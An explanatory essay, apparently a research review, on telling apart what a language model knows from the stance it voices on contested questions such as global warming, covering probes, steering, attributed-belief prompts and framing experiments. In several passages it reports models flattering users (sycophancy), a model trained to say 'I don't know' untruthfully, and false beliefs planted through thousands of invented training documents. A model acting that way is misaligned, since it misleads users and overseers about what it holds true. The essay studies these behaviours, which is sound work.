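# Separating what a language model knows from the stance it expresses on contested questions

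## What a model knows, what it says, and why the two can differ

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it first on a very large body of human writing and then train it again to behave as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. An assistant's answers to political questions can shift with the wording of the question, the apparent politics of the person asking, or the character it has been told to play. A model whose answers shift may still have accurate information. Researchers therefore try to measure what a model knows about a disputed matter separately from its stance, meaning the side its answer takes in a given context.

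Global warming makes a convenient example, because a user can raise it in quite different ways:

- Is human activity the main cause of global warming since the mid-twentieth century?
- What do most climate scientists think is the main cause?
- I'm a lifelong conservative and I'm tired of the alarmism. Are people really causing this?
- Should the government tax carbon emissions?

The plain question concerns a politicized fact, one that anyone can check against the evidence but that political camps still disagree about. The correct answer is yes. The question about climate scientists is also factual, but it is about what a group of people believes. Someone who denies the warming itself can answer such an attributed-belief prompt correctly, a pattern that Dan Kahan's surveys found among Americans. The conservative's question has the same correct answer as the plain one and differs only in who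 is asking. Comparing the two is therefore a framing manipulation, an experiment that changes the wording, premise, asker or task while keeping the underlying question the same. The carbon tax question is a value question because it concerns what ought to be done, which facts alone cannot settle.

### Facts, values and questions that mix them

On a politicized fact, we can compare a model's answer with the truth and with what the same model says in other contexts. If it gives a conservative user a vaguer answer than it gives everyone else, something other than its knowledge has affected the reply. Whether to support a carbon tax has no correct answer to compare against, so repeated testing can establish only which position a model takes, how often, and how easily it abandons that position. This is one reason to prefer the word "stance" to "bias". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis,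 2026) uses "stance" because "bias" in the social sciences implies a departure from rationality or fairness, and a position in an ongoing political debate need not be one.

The difference between knowledge and stance matters when researchers describe a model's answers to value questions as beliefs. In *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on a left-right scale. They then repeated each statement with an argument for or against it. They labelled an opinion a true left or right belief if it stayed the same, and pretending if it flipped. Between 58% and 95% of responses stayed consistent in the left-leaning models, and between 68% and 89% in the right-leaning ones. These figures are useful for measuring how firmly the models hold their opinions, but they aren't evidence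 of knowledge. "Pretending" also seems too strong a word for a changed answer, since a model that drops its support for a policy after a good counterargument may simply be easy to persuade.

Many real questions mix fact and value. Whether climate policy is worth its cost depends on estimates of damage and expense, which evidence can improve, but also on how much weight people alive today should give to people born later. A fair test has to separate these parts first, which is hard to do. Chalkidis sorted prompts on six contested topics, including climate change, into requests for writing help, for information and for the model's opinion, counting every value-laden or speculative question as a request for opinion. When two human annotators tried to identify these intents in prompts from real users, they scored 0.97 out of 1 on writing requests but only 0.40 on requests for information and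 0.27 on requests for opinion. On prompts that a language model had written to order, the scores for information and opinion were 0.77 and 0.79. Fact and value are probably much easier to separate in test sets than in ordinary use.

Forecasts fall between the two because they concern matters of fact that nobody can check now. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) exclude the claim that "climate change will cause a global economic recession by 2050" as a test item because experts have not settled it. A large part of a politicized topic therefore cannot be checked.

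A value question can, however, be turned into a factual one by asking what position someone else takes on it. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) describes a German test in which models had to predict whether a party agreed with a political proposition, was neutral or disagreed. The answer key contained 4,788 official positions from 64 parties. A model could predict all of them correctly without showing which party it would side with when speaking for itself.

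### What it can mean for a model to know something

A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, and a model may reproduce a stock sentence about the climate without connecting it to anything else. In practice, we can say a model knows a fact if several independent methods show that it holds accurate information about it, regardless of what it says in any one answer.

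Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a model knows a fact, such as what causes warming. A model that knows this should answer correctly across many wordings of the question, including negated ones, and keep to that answer when a user objects. It should also rely on the fact in later reasoning when nobody has mentioned it, for instance when advising a coastal town on flood defences. Finally, researchers may be able to read the information from the numbers the model computes internally before it answers.

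Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned the last three into a measure they call belief depth. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test whether the model used this claim, they had it write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether a claim was robust, they had a second model argue against it for four turns. When they planted a claim with a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the model used it in tasks but often gave it up when challenged. When they instead trained the model further on some 40,000 invented documents, the claims mostly survived.

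The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Knowledge in this sense comes in degrees, and a researcher who runs only one of the tests can get a misleading answer. A deeply planted belief can also be false, as it was in the cake model, so the definition of knowledge must still require accuracy.

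### Activations, probes and steering

As a model processes text, each layer turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The activations at the last layer determine which word comes next. Researchers with access to the model can record all of its activations, but they have no comparable access to a human brain. Some therefore look for a model's knowledge in its activations instead of relying on its answers.

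A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect some property of the text. For truth, the researcher feeds the model statements whose truth is settled, records the activation vector h at the end of each one, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, for example, trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. The weights w define a truth direction, along which the probe separates the two groups, and the researcher can then take a reading for a new statement. The trouble lies in the settled statements. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on such material "true" coincides with other properties, among them "accepted by the scientific community" and "easy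 to verify online". For human-caused warming this is an acute problem, because a probe that had found only what scientists accept would give the same reading as one that had found truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, raise a further possibility, that a supposed truth direction follows whichever answer the conversation calls for.

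Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction w to the activations h while the model is running, giving h + αw, and checks whether the answer changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model switches from recommending the umbrella to recommending the newspaper, it was probably using that representation to choose. A probe alone can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

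### Whether this amounts to belief

Some philosophers and computer scientists object to using the word "know" for language models. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers a model that correctly answers that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. He argues that the bare model has only captured that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow that question, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. The model has no access to a world against which it could check its words. He does allow that a model stores knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, and the operational definition needs little more than that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that words have literal meaning only if the right kind of intention lies behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If they are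 right, a model cannot, strictly speaking, assert anything about the climate. Readers would still take its words as assertions, and one could still compare the outputs.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer the argument from word prediction by comparing training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth because it helped them reproduce. A system trained to predict text could likewise come to track the truth because it helps with prediction. Whether a given model does so is an empirical question, and they propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model is expected to get right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's output.

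Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put a behavioural version of the question to the test. They gave each of nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 different questions. Some requested a probability, and others a decision, which might take the form of a bet or a choice with stated costs for each kind of error. They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes/no decision j the assumption reads

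logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constants α_j and β_j belong to the question and stay the same from case to case. Only z varies with the case, and a higher z must always make "yes" more likely. If the model's responses were a jumble, no value of z would predict them. For the most capable models it predicted them well. Given two cases, the fitted model ranked the responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions also moved with the framing, so that many demanded more certainty when the same choice appeared as a bet.

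This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to strong models helps predict their behaviour, though Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still decline to call it belief. None of their three areas is politically charged, and they varied the form of the decision but not who was asking, so the coherence they found might not hold when the asker is a self-declared conservative.

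It is also unclear what the beliefs would belong to. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then continued each line of reasoning repeatedly. The starting line of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities the models gave for a case. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to leave the deeper dispute aside, and attributes them to the thread of a conversation rather than to the model as a whole. The operational vocabulary does not require settling this question, because knowledge describes information that a model can use across many conversations, and stance describes what it does in one.

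### How a default persona forms

The first phase of training, pretraining, teaches a model to continue text by many authors, including climate scientists, sceptical columnists, oil company press officers and teenagers arguing online. To continue a sceptical columnist's article well, the model has to predict what the columnist would write, and the truth about the climate is of limited help. The model therefore learns facts about warming and also facts about who says what about it.

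Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, conclude that a model fresh from pretraining has no "true authentic voice". It plays whatever character the preceding text suggests, or more precisely, it keeps a range of characters open. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the model to think of an object, asks questions about it, and then has the model reveal it. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Such a model may answer a question about global warming in the same way, giving the answer of whichever character the surrounding text suggests.

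Post-training, the next stage, turns this text predictor into an assistant with set habits. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear". The resulting tendency to shift an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want is called sycophancy. It doesn't require a gap in the model's information. If anything, a model needs to know a fair amount about conservatives, for example, to guess what a conservative user would like to hear about the climate.

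Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, or characters with their own traits and opinions, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly deal with this character, and the underlying model is somewhat like a novelist who writes its lines. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have meant the character to be wrong or may not have known better, and the line alone doesn't show which. Similarly, a model's answer about global warming doesn't by itself show what the model knows, whether the answer comes from the default persona or from one that a user has assigned. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains, and Shanahan and colleagues were unsure whether their own picture would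 still apply after post-training.

### Six explanations for a slanted answer

Suppose a model tells a conservative user that scientists are still arguing about what causes global warming. At least six things could have produced that reply, and each would lead to different results in other situations.

- Ignorance. The model never absorbed the fact, or absorbed it in a muddle. It should then do badly on the plain question too, and its answers should scatter. Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating a reply many times, since invented answers vary widely in meaning while an error stored in the model's weights comes back much the same.
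- A tilted belief. The model holds wrong information firmly, gives it to every asker, defends it and reasons from it. Such a model is honest but inaccurate, if honesty means agreement between what it says and what it holds to be true, and accuracy means agreement between what it says and the facts.
- Accommodation of the user. The answer follows the asker, so a self-declared progressive gets a different one. The user's leaning can also arrive as a false premise inside the question. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) compares direct questions, which show whether a model has a political fact, with loaded questions that take a falsehood for granted. A model that gets the direct question right and lets the loaded one pass has accommodated the user.
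- Role-play. The answer belongs to a character, perhaps one that a system prompt assigned, and changes when the character does, even if the user stays the same.
- Trained reticence. Post-training has taught the model to hedge or decline on political subjects. It asserts nothing false, and the information should come out by a less direct route.
- Trained suppression. Post-training has taught the model to deny the fact or to replace it with an approved version. Marks and colleagues draw the line between this and reticence in a discussion of secret instructions, where a model might reply "I can't say" or, untruthfully, "I don't know". They predict that training on the untruthful reply would produce a persona more willing to lie in general.

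More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and some are hard to tell apart by questioning alone. A model that denies a fact because of its training may look exactly like one that never learned it. In a single conversation, deliberate deception can look like sincere error. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer who misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. Each buyer hears a consistent story, so detecting the deception requires comparing the two conversations.

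A model can also answer correctly without knowing the answer. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, ChatGPT disproportionately rejected statements connected with the AfD, a German far-right party, even when it lacked the underlying knowledge. Such rejections will sometimes be correct, and a test that scored only correct answers would count them as knowledge.

Fewer of these explanations apply to the carbon tax. A model may be ignorant or mistaken about how such a tax affects emissions, but whether a government should have one has no correct answer for the model to know. A leaning on that question can come from the user, an assigned role, a trained habit of staying silent or taking an approved line, or a position that training has given the default persona, with no hidden answer behind it.

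## Questions about what other people believe

Survey researchers encountered the gap between knowledge and stance in people long before anyone tested a language model. A standard true-or-false item in US surveys of scientific literacy is "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". Only about half of Americans answer "true". The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, dropped the item from its 2010 report on public knowledge of science. Officials defended the decision by calling the item a flawed indicator of what people know, according to Physics Today's *A fresh look required for S&T indicators survey* (2010).

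In these surveys, more people agreed with a contested scientific statement when the wording attributed it to a theory or to scientists. In 2012 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, gave half its respondents its usual statement about evolution and the other half the same statement with "According to the theory of evolution" in front of it. The National Center for Science Education's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* reports that 48% answered "true" to the plain version and 72% to the prefaced one. Putting "according to astronomers" before a statement about the big bang raised agreement from 39% to 60%. Dan Kahan, a Yale researcher who studies why people disagree about science, repeated the evolution comparison with a sample of 2,000 and got 55% and 81%, as his Cultural Cognition Project reported.

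Mentioning astronomers might produce more correct answers just by tipping people off, which wouldn't make the question better. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) describes a check on this. People who got the prefaced evolution item right scored 1.7 points higher on a nine-point test of other scientific facts than people who got it wrong. The difference was 1.1 points for the plain item and 1 point for a version about elephants instead of humans. The preface therefore seems to make the item a better measure of general science knowledge, while replacing humans with elephants does not.

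### Kahan's measurement problem

In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan examined whose answers changed. On the plain evolution item, a fairly secular person with average science comprehension had an 80% chance of answering "true", while a fairly religious person with the same comprehension had about a 30% chance. For religious people in the top 1% of science comprehension, the chance was about 23%, although people at that level had a 79% chance of solving a hard probability problem about breast cancer screening. With the preface, the difference between religious and secular respondents disappeared.

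Kahan calls this the measurement problem. A question meant to measure what people know can end up measuring who they are. He argues that the same thing happens with questions about global warming. In the spring of 2014 he surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Among those to the left of the average political outlook, 75% said that human activity was the main cause of warming, compared with 22% of those to the right. Poor science comprehension can't easily explain this gap, because the gap widened as comprehension rose. At one standard deviation above the mean in science comprehension, a liberal Democrat had a 90% chance of accepting human-caused warming and a conservative Republican had a 13% chance.

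Kahan gave the same people a climate science test in which most items began "Climate scientists believe that" or similar wording. Scores rose with general science comprehension, equally on the left and the right, but were unrelated to whether a person accepted human-caused warming. Conservative Republicans were as likely as liberal Democrats to know that scientists blame carbon dioxide for rising temperatures, and at an average score they had a better than 70% chance of knowing that scientists expect coastal flooding. Yet the people who did best on the test were also the most polarised when he asked what they believed themselves.

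Kahan concludes that people's belief in climate change "expresses who they are". He doesn't consider this irrational, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but may greatly affect how her friends and colleagues treat her.

The climate test is weaker evidence of knowledge than the headline result suggests, though. Most respondents also attributed views to climate scientists that the scientists don't hold. At an average score, a liberal Democrat had an 80% chance of saying that scientists expect warming to increase skin cancer, and a conservative Republican had a 70% chance. Only about one in ten people at that level knew that melting the North Pole's ice would not raise sea levels, because the ice is already afloat. Kahan included such items on purpose, and he infers that most people on both sides were answering from a general feeling that climate change is dangerous. He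 thinks that feeling is all a citizen needs. But these people would also have scored very well on a test made up only of true and alarming statements.

A question about what other people believe can still prompt respondents to take a side. When pollsters ask whether there is a scientific consensus on human-caused warming, the answers split along political lines, even though the question is about scientists. Kahan attributes this to campaigners turning the consensus into a slogan, so that a sceptic hears the question as an insult. If he is right, naming a third party helps only when the wording lets people answer without taking a side.

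### Paying people to be right

Kahan's sceptics may sincerely doubt human-caused warming while knowing what scientists think. Other partisans may not believe the answers they give. Political scientists use the term "expressive responding" for giving an answer that flatters one's party in order to show support for it. If partisans are doing this, rewarding accurate answers should reduce it.

Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber tested this in two experiments. They asked everyone factual questions about politics and offered some people money for correct answers. The money reduced the differences between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other, according to Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. Prior, Sood and Khanna asked about the state of the economy, which supporters of the president's party usually describe more favourably. They offered some respondents money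 and showed others a message saying that accurate answers mattered to the researchers. Markus Prior wrote in an early summary, published by Washington Monthly, that the money and the message each cut the partisan difference by about half.

It is harder to say what the remaining half consists of. Take a question with two possible answers, one of which embarrasses the respondent's party. She thinks the embarrassing answer is correct with probability q. A correct answer earns her m dollars, and the satisfaction of giving the flattering one is worth c dollars to her. Switching to the embarrassing answer raises her chance of payment from 1 − q to q, so it is worth her while only if

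m(2q − 1) > c.

With a payment of one dollar and q = 0.95, she switches unless the satisfaction is worth at least 90 cents to her. With q = 0.55, satisfaction worth ten cents is enough to keep her cheering. Payment therefore has little effect on people who are unsure, and some of the gap that remains may still be expressive. The rest could be sincere disagreement between people who follow different news or interpret the same news differently.

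A paid answer may not reflect a belief either. A respondent who wants the money should give whatever answer she expects the researchers to mark as correct, even if she doesn't believe it. Ordinary polls also complicate the comparison, because encouraging people to guess when they don't know can widen partisan gaps. A more basic difficulty, according to the review article *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, is that people form many survey answers on the spot instead of reporting beliefs they already had. In those cases, there may be no settled belief behind either the paid or the unpaid answer. Nobody pays people to be accurate when they vote, so their unpaid answers may be a better guide to how they act.

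### Asking a model about scientists and voters

Payment has no obvious equivalent for a language model, but attribution only requires changing the question to ask what other people believe. There are good reasons to expect this to work. For example, a question about what climate scientists believe doesn't ask for the model's own view, so trained reticence should matter less, and a model learns in pretraining who says what about the climate. A researcher can also ask what answer the user would like to hear.

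The useful information comes from comparing several answers. The table below illustrates this with four imaginary models and the question of whether human activity is the main cause of global warming. Kahan's 2014 figures suggest that most Democrats would answer "yes" and most Republicans "no".

| Imaginary model | Is it so? | What do most climate scientists hold? | What do most Democratic voters hold? | What do most Republican voters hold? |
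|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | It's still debated | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | No | They are divided | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Attribution is good at finding cases like Model B, which can report the scientists' view but doesn't give it as its own answer. A lack of information about climate science therefore can't be the whole explanation. Trained reticence, an assigned role or deference to a sceptical user could each produce this pattern. Model C is much less clear, because ignorance, a tilted belief and trained suppression could each produce its answers. Model D looks the same as Model A until the question about Republicans, where it appears to give the true answer regardless of who the question is about. A researcher who asked only about scientists would miss this, because the scientists are right on this subject.

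Even Model B's answers don't show that it treats human-caused warming as true. A student who rejects evolution can pass a biology exam, and a model can explain what astrologers say about people born in August without giving astrology any credit. Kahan accepts that his respondents may have attributed statements to scientists that they didn't believe themselves. This doesn't concern him, because he wanted to measure their grasp of scientific opinion, but it matters a lot for a claim about what a model holds true. Inferring "the model holds p" from "the model reports that scientists hold p" requires the further premise that the model treats scientists as reliable about p. Asking the model for advice on a town's flood defences would test that premise, because the advice depends on p without any mention of scientists.

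A full version of Kahan's design for models would test the same politicized facts in both plain and attributed form, include items like the one on skin cancer that a model would get wrong if it relied on a general impression, and cover groups that are wrong as well as groups that are right. KaBLE, a test of how models handle belief and fact, and two studies of party positions each do part of this. KaBLE uses claims with clear-cut answers instead of politically disputed ones. The party studies cover disputed subjects but have no plain question to compare with the attributed one, since a party's position is itself the fact being asked about.

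### When fact-checking gets in the way

In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced the KaBLE benchmark. In one of its tasks, a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, whether X is true or false.

Models often fail to acknowledge a user's belief when it is false. The later journal version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. These models judged true and false statements correctly about 91% of the time, so they weren't short of information. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", falsehood reduced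 the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models. This is encouraging for questions about scientists and voters, which also concern third parties.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, examined why models get the first-person version wrong. They gave ten open-weight models 1,000 statements, half of them false, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true statements than on false ones. The gap grew to 49 points with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false statements.

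One would expect that reversal if the models were answering a different question. A model that checks X and finds it false will tend to say yes when the user doubts X. To test this, Nguyen and Salim had another model sort a sample of the written reasoning that preceded the answers. About 43% of the sample mainly checked the claim. When the claim was false, these responses acknowledged the user's belief only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

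Nguyen and Salim point out that such a correlation could arise because some prompts provoke both fact-checking and errors, so they also varied the instructions. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them that they must fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. Evidently the models could do the task but had been fact-checking by default.

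Nguyen and Salim also intervened inside the models, reducing the weight (called attention) that the words of the claim had in computing the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised average accuracy on the belief question from 73.9% to 82.4% and barely changed accuracy on whether the claim was true. The effect was small, mixed or absent in the other nine models, so the instruction experiment is much stronger evidence. All of this evidence comes from open-weight models in single-turn exchanges, and closed frontier models may behave differently.

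One of the larger gaps may be partly due to the word "remember", which normally implies that the thing remembered is true. "No" is therefore arguably a correct answer when a user asks whether she vaguely remembers something that never happened, but Nguyen and Salim count it as an error. "I am certain" carries no such implication and produced nearly as large a gap, so the main finding doesn't depend on the meaning of "remember".

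In attributed-belief prompts, a model's view of the facts can influence its report of what somebody believes. This is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. It could also make a real model answer like the imaginary Model D, and only a question about people who are mistaken would reveal this.

The verb may also matter in questions about third parties. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open-weight models, compared stories that state what a character thinks with stories that only show where he looks for something. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to him when the story said "John thinks". "What do climate scientists think?" might likewise faintly suggest that they are wrong. The effect may not extend to scientists, but it is easy to check by asking the question with several verbs.

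### What parties stand for

Party positions suit attributed-belief prompts because the parties themselves can supply the correct answers. For *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice tool for which parties state whether they agree with a list of political claims. They selected 38 claims from the 2024 European election and four German parties, ranging from the left-wing Die Linke to the far-right AfD. They asked about each position in two ways, one where the correct answer was "yes" and one where it was "no". For example, a direct question might be "Is it true that the AfD favours permanent border controls within the EU?", to which the correct answer is "yes".

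They also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters resented the fact that the AfD was not in favour of those controls. The best reply corrects the false premise. Each model answered every question three times.

| Model | Correct when the answer was "yes" | Correct when the answer was "no" | Rejected the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% |
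| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% |

The first two columns concern the same facts, so a model answering only from knowledge of the positions would score about equally in both. GPT-4o and Mistral were much better at confirming a true statement than at denying a false one. A researcher who had asked only the "yes" questions would have concluded that Mistral knew four positions in five, when much of its score came from a tendency to agree. Llama scored close to chance on both, possibly because some positions were published too late for its training data. Asking what other people believe removes the need to take a political side, but not the pressure to agree with the person asking.

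The loaded questions increase that pressure. To separate its effect from ignorance, Lachenmaier and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of the six direct answers on the same position a model had got right. Where GPT-4o got all six right, it rejected the false premise in all three attempts on only about 53% of the loaded questions. On the rest, it let the falsehood pass or gave an unclear reply at least once. Where it got at most one direct answer right, it accepted the premise in all three attempts on 85% of the questions. Knowing a position clearly helped GPT-4o reject false premises about it, but often wasn't enough. The models tested are from 2024, two of them small, and newer ones may well correct users more often.

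The party comparison also shows that how often GPT-4o corrected false premises about a party was a poor guide to how much it knew about that party, though a bias test could easily confuse the two. GPT-4o had no firmly false beliefs about the positions of the AfD or the centre-right CDU/CSU, but it had some about those of the left-leaning parties. When it knew a party's position, it corrected false premises most reliably for the AfD and Die Linke, the parties at the two ends of the spectrum. Lachenmaier and colleagues leave open whether this pattern reflects political bias or a human habit of challenging controversial claims.

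The questions so far have had yes-or-no answers, but many questions about groups concern degree. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) asked seven models how much eight parties in Japan and South Korea emphasize issues such as environmental protection and the military. The answer key came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders sort each statement in a party's manifesto into a policy category. The key measures how much a party wrote about an issue, not which side it took. In one set of prompts, a model had to place a single party on a four-level scale from "not really addressed" to "core priority". In the other, it had to say which of a country's four parties emphasized the issue most and which least.

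The models picked out the party with the most emphasis 58.1% of the time, while always naming the most frequent winner would have scored 22.2%. When they placed a single party, they chose the right level only 22.4% of the time, which is worse than the 37.9% from always choosing the lowest level. Accepting answers one level off raised their score to 58.8%, but giving the same answer every time would then have scored 80.7%. Only the first of the two scores near 58% beats its baseline, so they don't show equal performance.

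The models' wrong placements still contained some correct information about how the parties compared. Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels each model had assigned them. When a single party ranked first, it was the correct one 52.8% of the time, close to the 60% that the models scored on the same cases when asked to compare the parties directly. Most of the error came from rating issues as higher priorities than they were. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, but only 33.7% of items had those ratings in the answer key.

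Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn the order without the amounts, because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another but rarely write down what share of a manifesto is about welfare. As evidence, they gave the models the correct levels in the prompt, and placement rose to 95.6%. This shows that the models could use the scale, but copying a supplied answer is very easy. The labels may be part of the problem. The answer key counts an issue as a core priority if it takes up at least 10% of the manifesto, but the question gave the labels without those thresholds. A model might have a fair idea of how much a party wrote about welfare but call it a "core priority" at a share below 10%. Attia and Chudziak acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of failure and propose testing finer scales.

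The way researchers extract an answer can also make a model appear to contradict itself. When each model had to end its reply with a labelled verdict, its direct choice of the party with the most emphasis agreed with its own placements 86.2% of the time. When Attia and Chudziak instead searched the prose for phrases such as "most" and took the nearest party name, agreement appeared to be only 58%. Much of that inconsistency came from the search method.

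If the same pattern holds for public opinion, a model might reliably identify Democrats as more likely than Republicans to accept human-caused warming but still be far off on the percentages. The model would then look ignorant if the voter questions in the climate example asked for the share of Republicans who accept it, and well informed if they asked which party accepts it more.

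## Experiments that change the wording, the asker or the assigned persona

Attributed-belief prompts avoid asking for a model's own answer. Framing manipulations ask for it repeatedly and change one thing about the context each time. Let y(q, c) be a model's average answer to question q in context c, over enough repetitions to even out chance. The researcher wants to know

shift = y(q, c₁) − y(q, c₀).

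A shift in the model's answer about a politicized fact, such as the cause of global warming, can't come from the model's information, which was the same both times.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A model that firmly held a false belief would give everyone the same wrong answer, and so would a model trained to deny the fact to all users. These experiments can therefore detect when a model is accommodating the user or playing a role, but not when its belief is biased or when it hides what it knows from everyone. Most published experiments use questions about values, so they reveal a lot about stance but little about knowledge.

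### Wording and premises

Political camps often have their own names for the same thing. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called POLI-SHIFT to test whether these names affect a model's answers. It covers ten contentious topics, including climate policy, abortion and the war in Gaza, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one set of paired questions, only the terms differ, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another set, the questions start from opposing premises, such as that immigration strains public services or that it brings growth. Ten models answered on a five-point scale and again in short free text, which three of the models then scored without being told which model had written it.

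Changing the terms moved the answers an average of 0.74 points toward the side that uses those terms, and changing the premise moved them 1.14 points. The terms mattered most on Gaza and gun control and least on immigration. In the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, a change of terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. The rate in the three closed models was 4.2%, but most of those reversals came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It reversed on 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed on at most 0.9%.

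Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so chance alone would produce some reversals, but it would move answers in both directions about equally often. In POLI-SHIFT, every model's answers moved, on average, toward the side the question signalled. This held for both terms and premises, and in both answer formats.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the rewording also changed the question somewhat. Unlike "undocumented migrants", "illegal immigrants" implies that the people broke the law, so a careful respondent might have reason to answer the two versions differently. The premises differ even more, because the researchers wrote each side's statements independently.

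The scoring of the multiple-choice premises can also make a habit of agreeing look like a change of stance. The researchers reverse the scale for statements from one side, so a model that strongly agrees with every statement scores 5 on one side's statements and 1 on the other's, an apparent shift of four points. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore describe this result as a difference in agreement, which need not be a change of policy stance. Free text has no agree-or-disagree scale, and premises had larger effects there in eight of the ten models. But a model may write about pressure on public services simply because the question mentioned it. The result for terms is smaller and easier to interpret.

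Politicized facts allow a cleaner test because the premise can be plainly false. The loaded questions about German party positions used such false premises, and GPT-4o failed to consistently reject them on nearly half of the questions about positions it knew. Framing can therefore affect a model's answer about a fact even when the model demonstrably has the right information.

### The person asking

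Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also kept the survey questions unchanged but first described the user to the model, using 2,700 imaginary people. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference, so the models evidently responded to the user's stated politics and inferred little about it from demographics. Whether a model answers at all can also depend on who is asking. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to give a usable answer so often, especially to conservative users, that the researchers left it out of this comparison.

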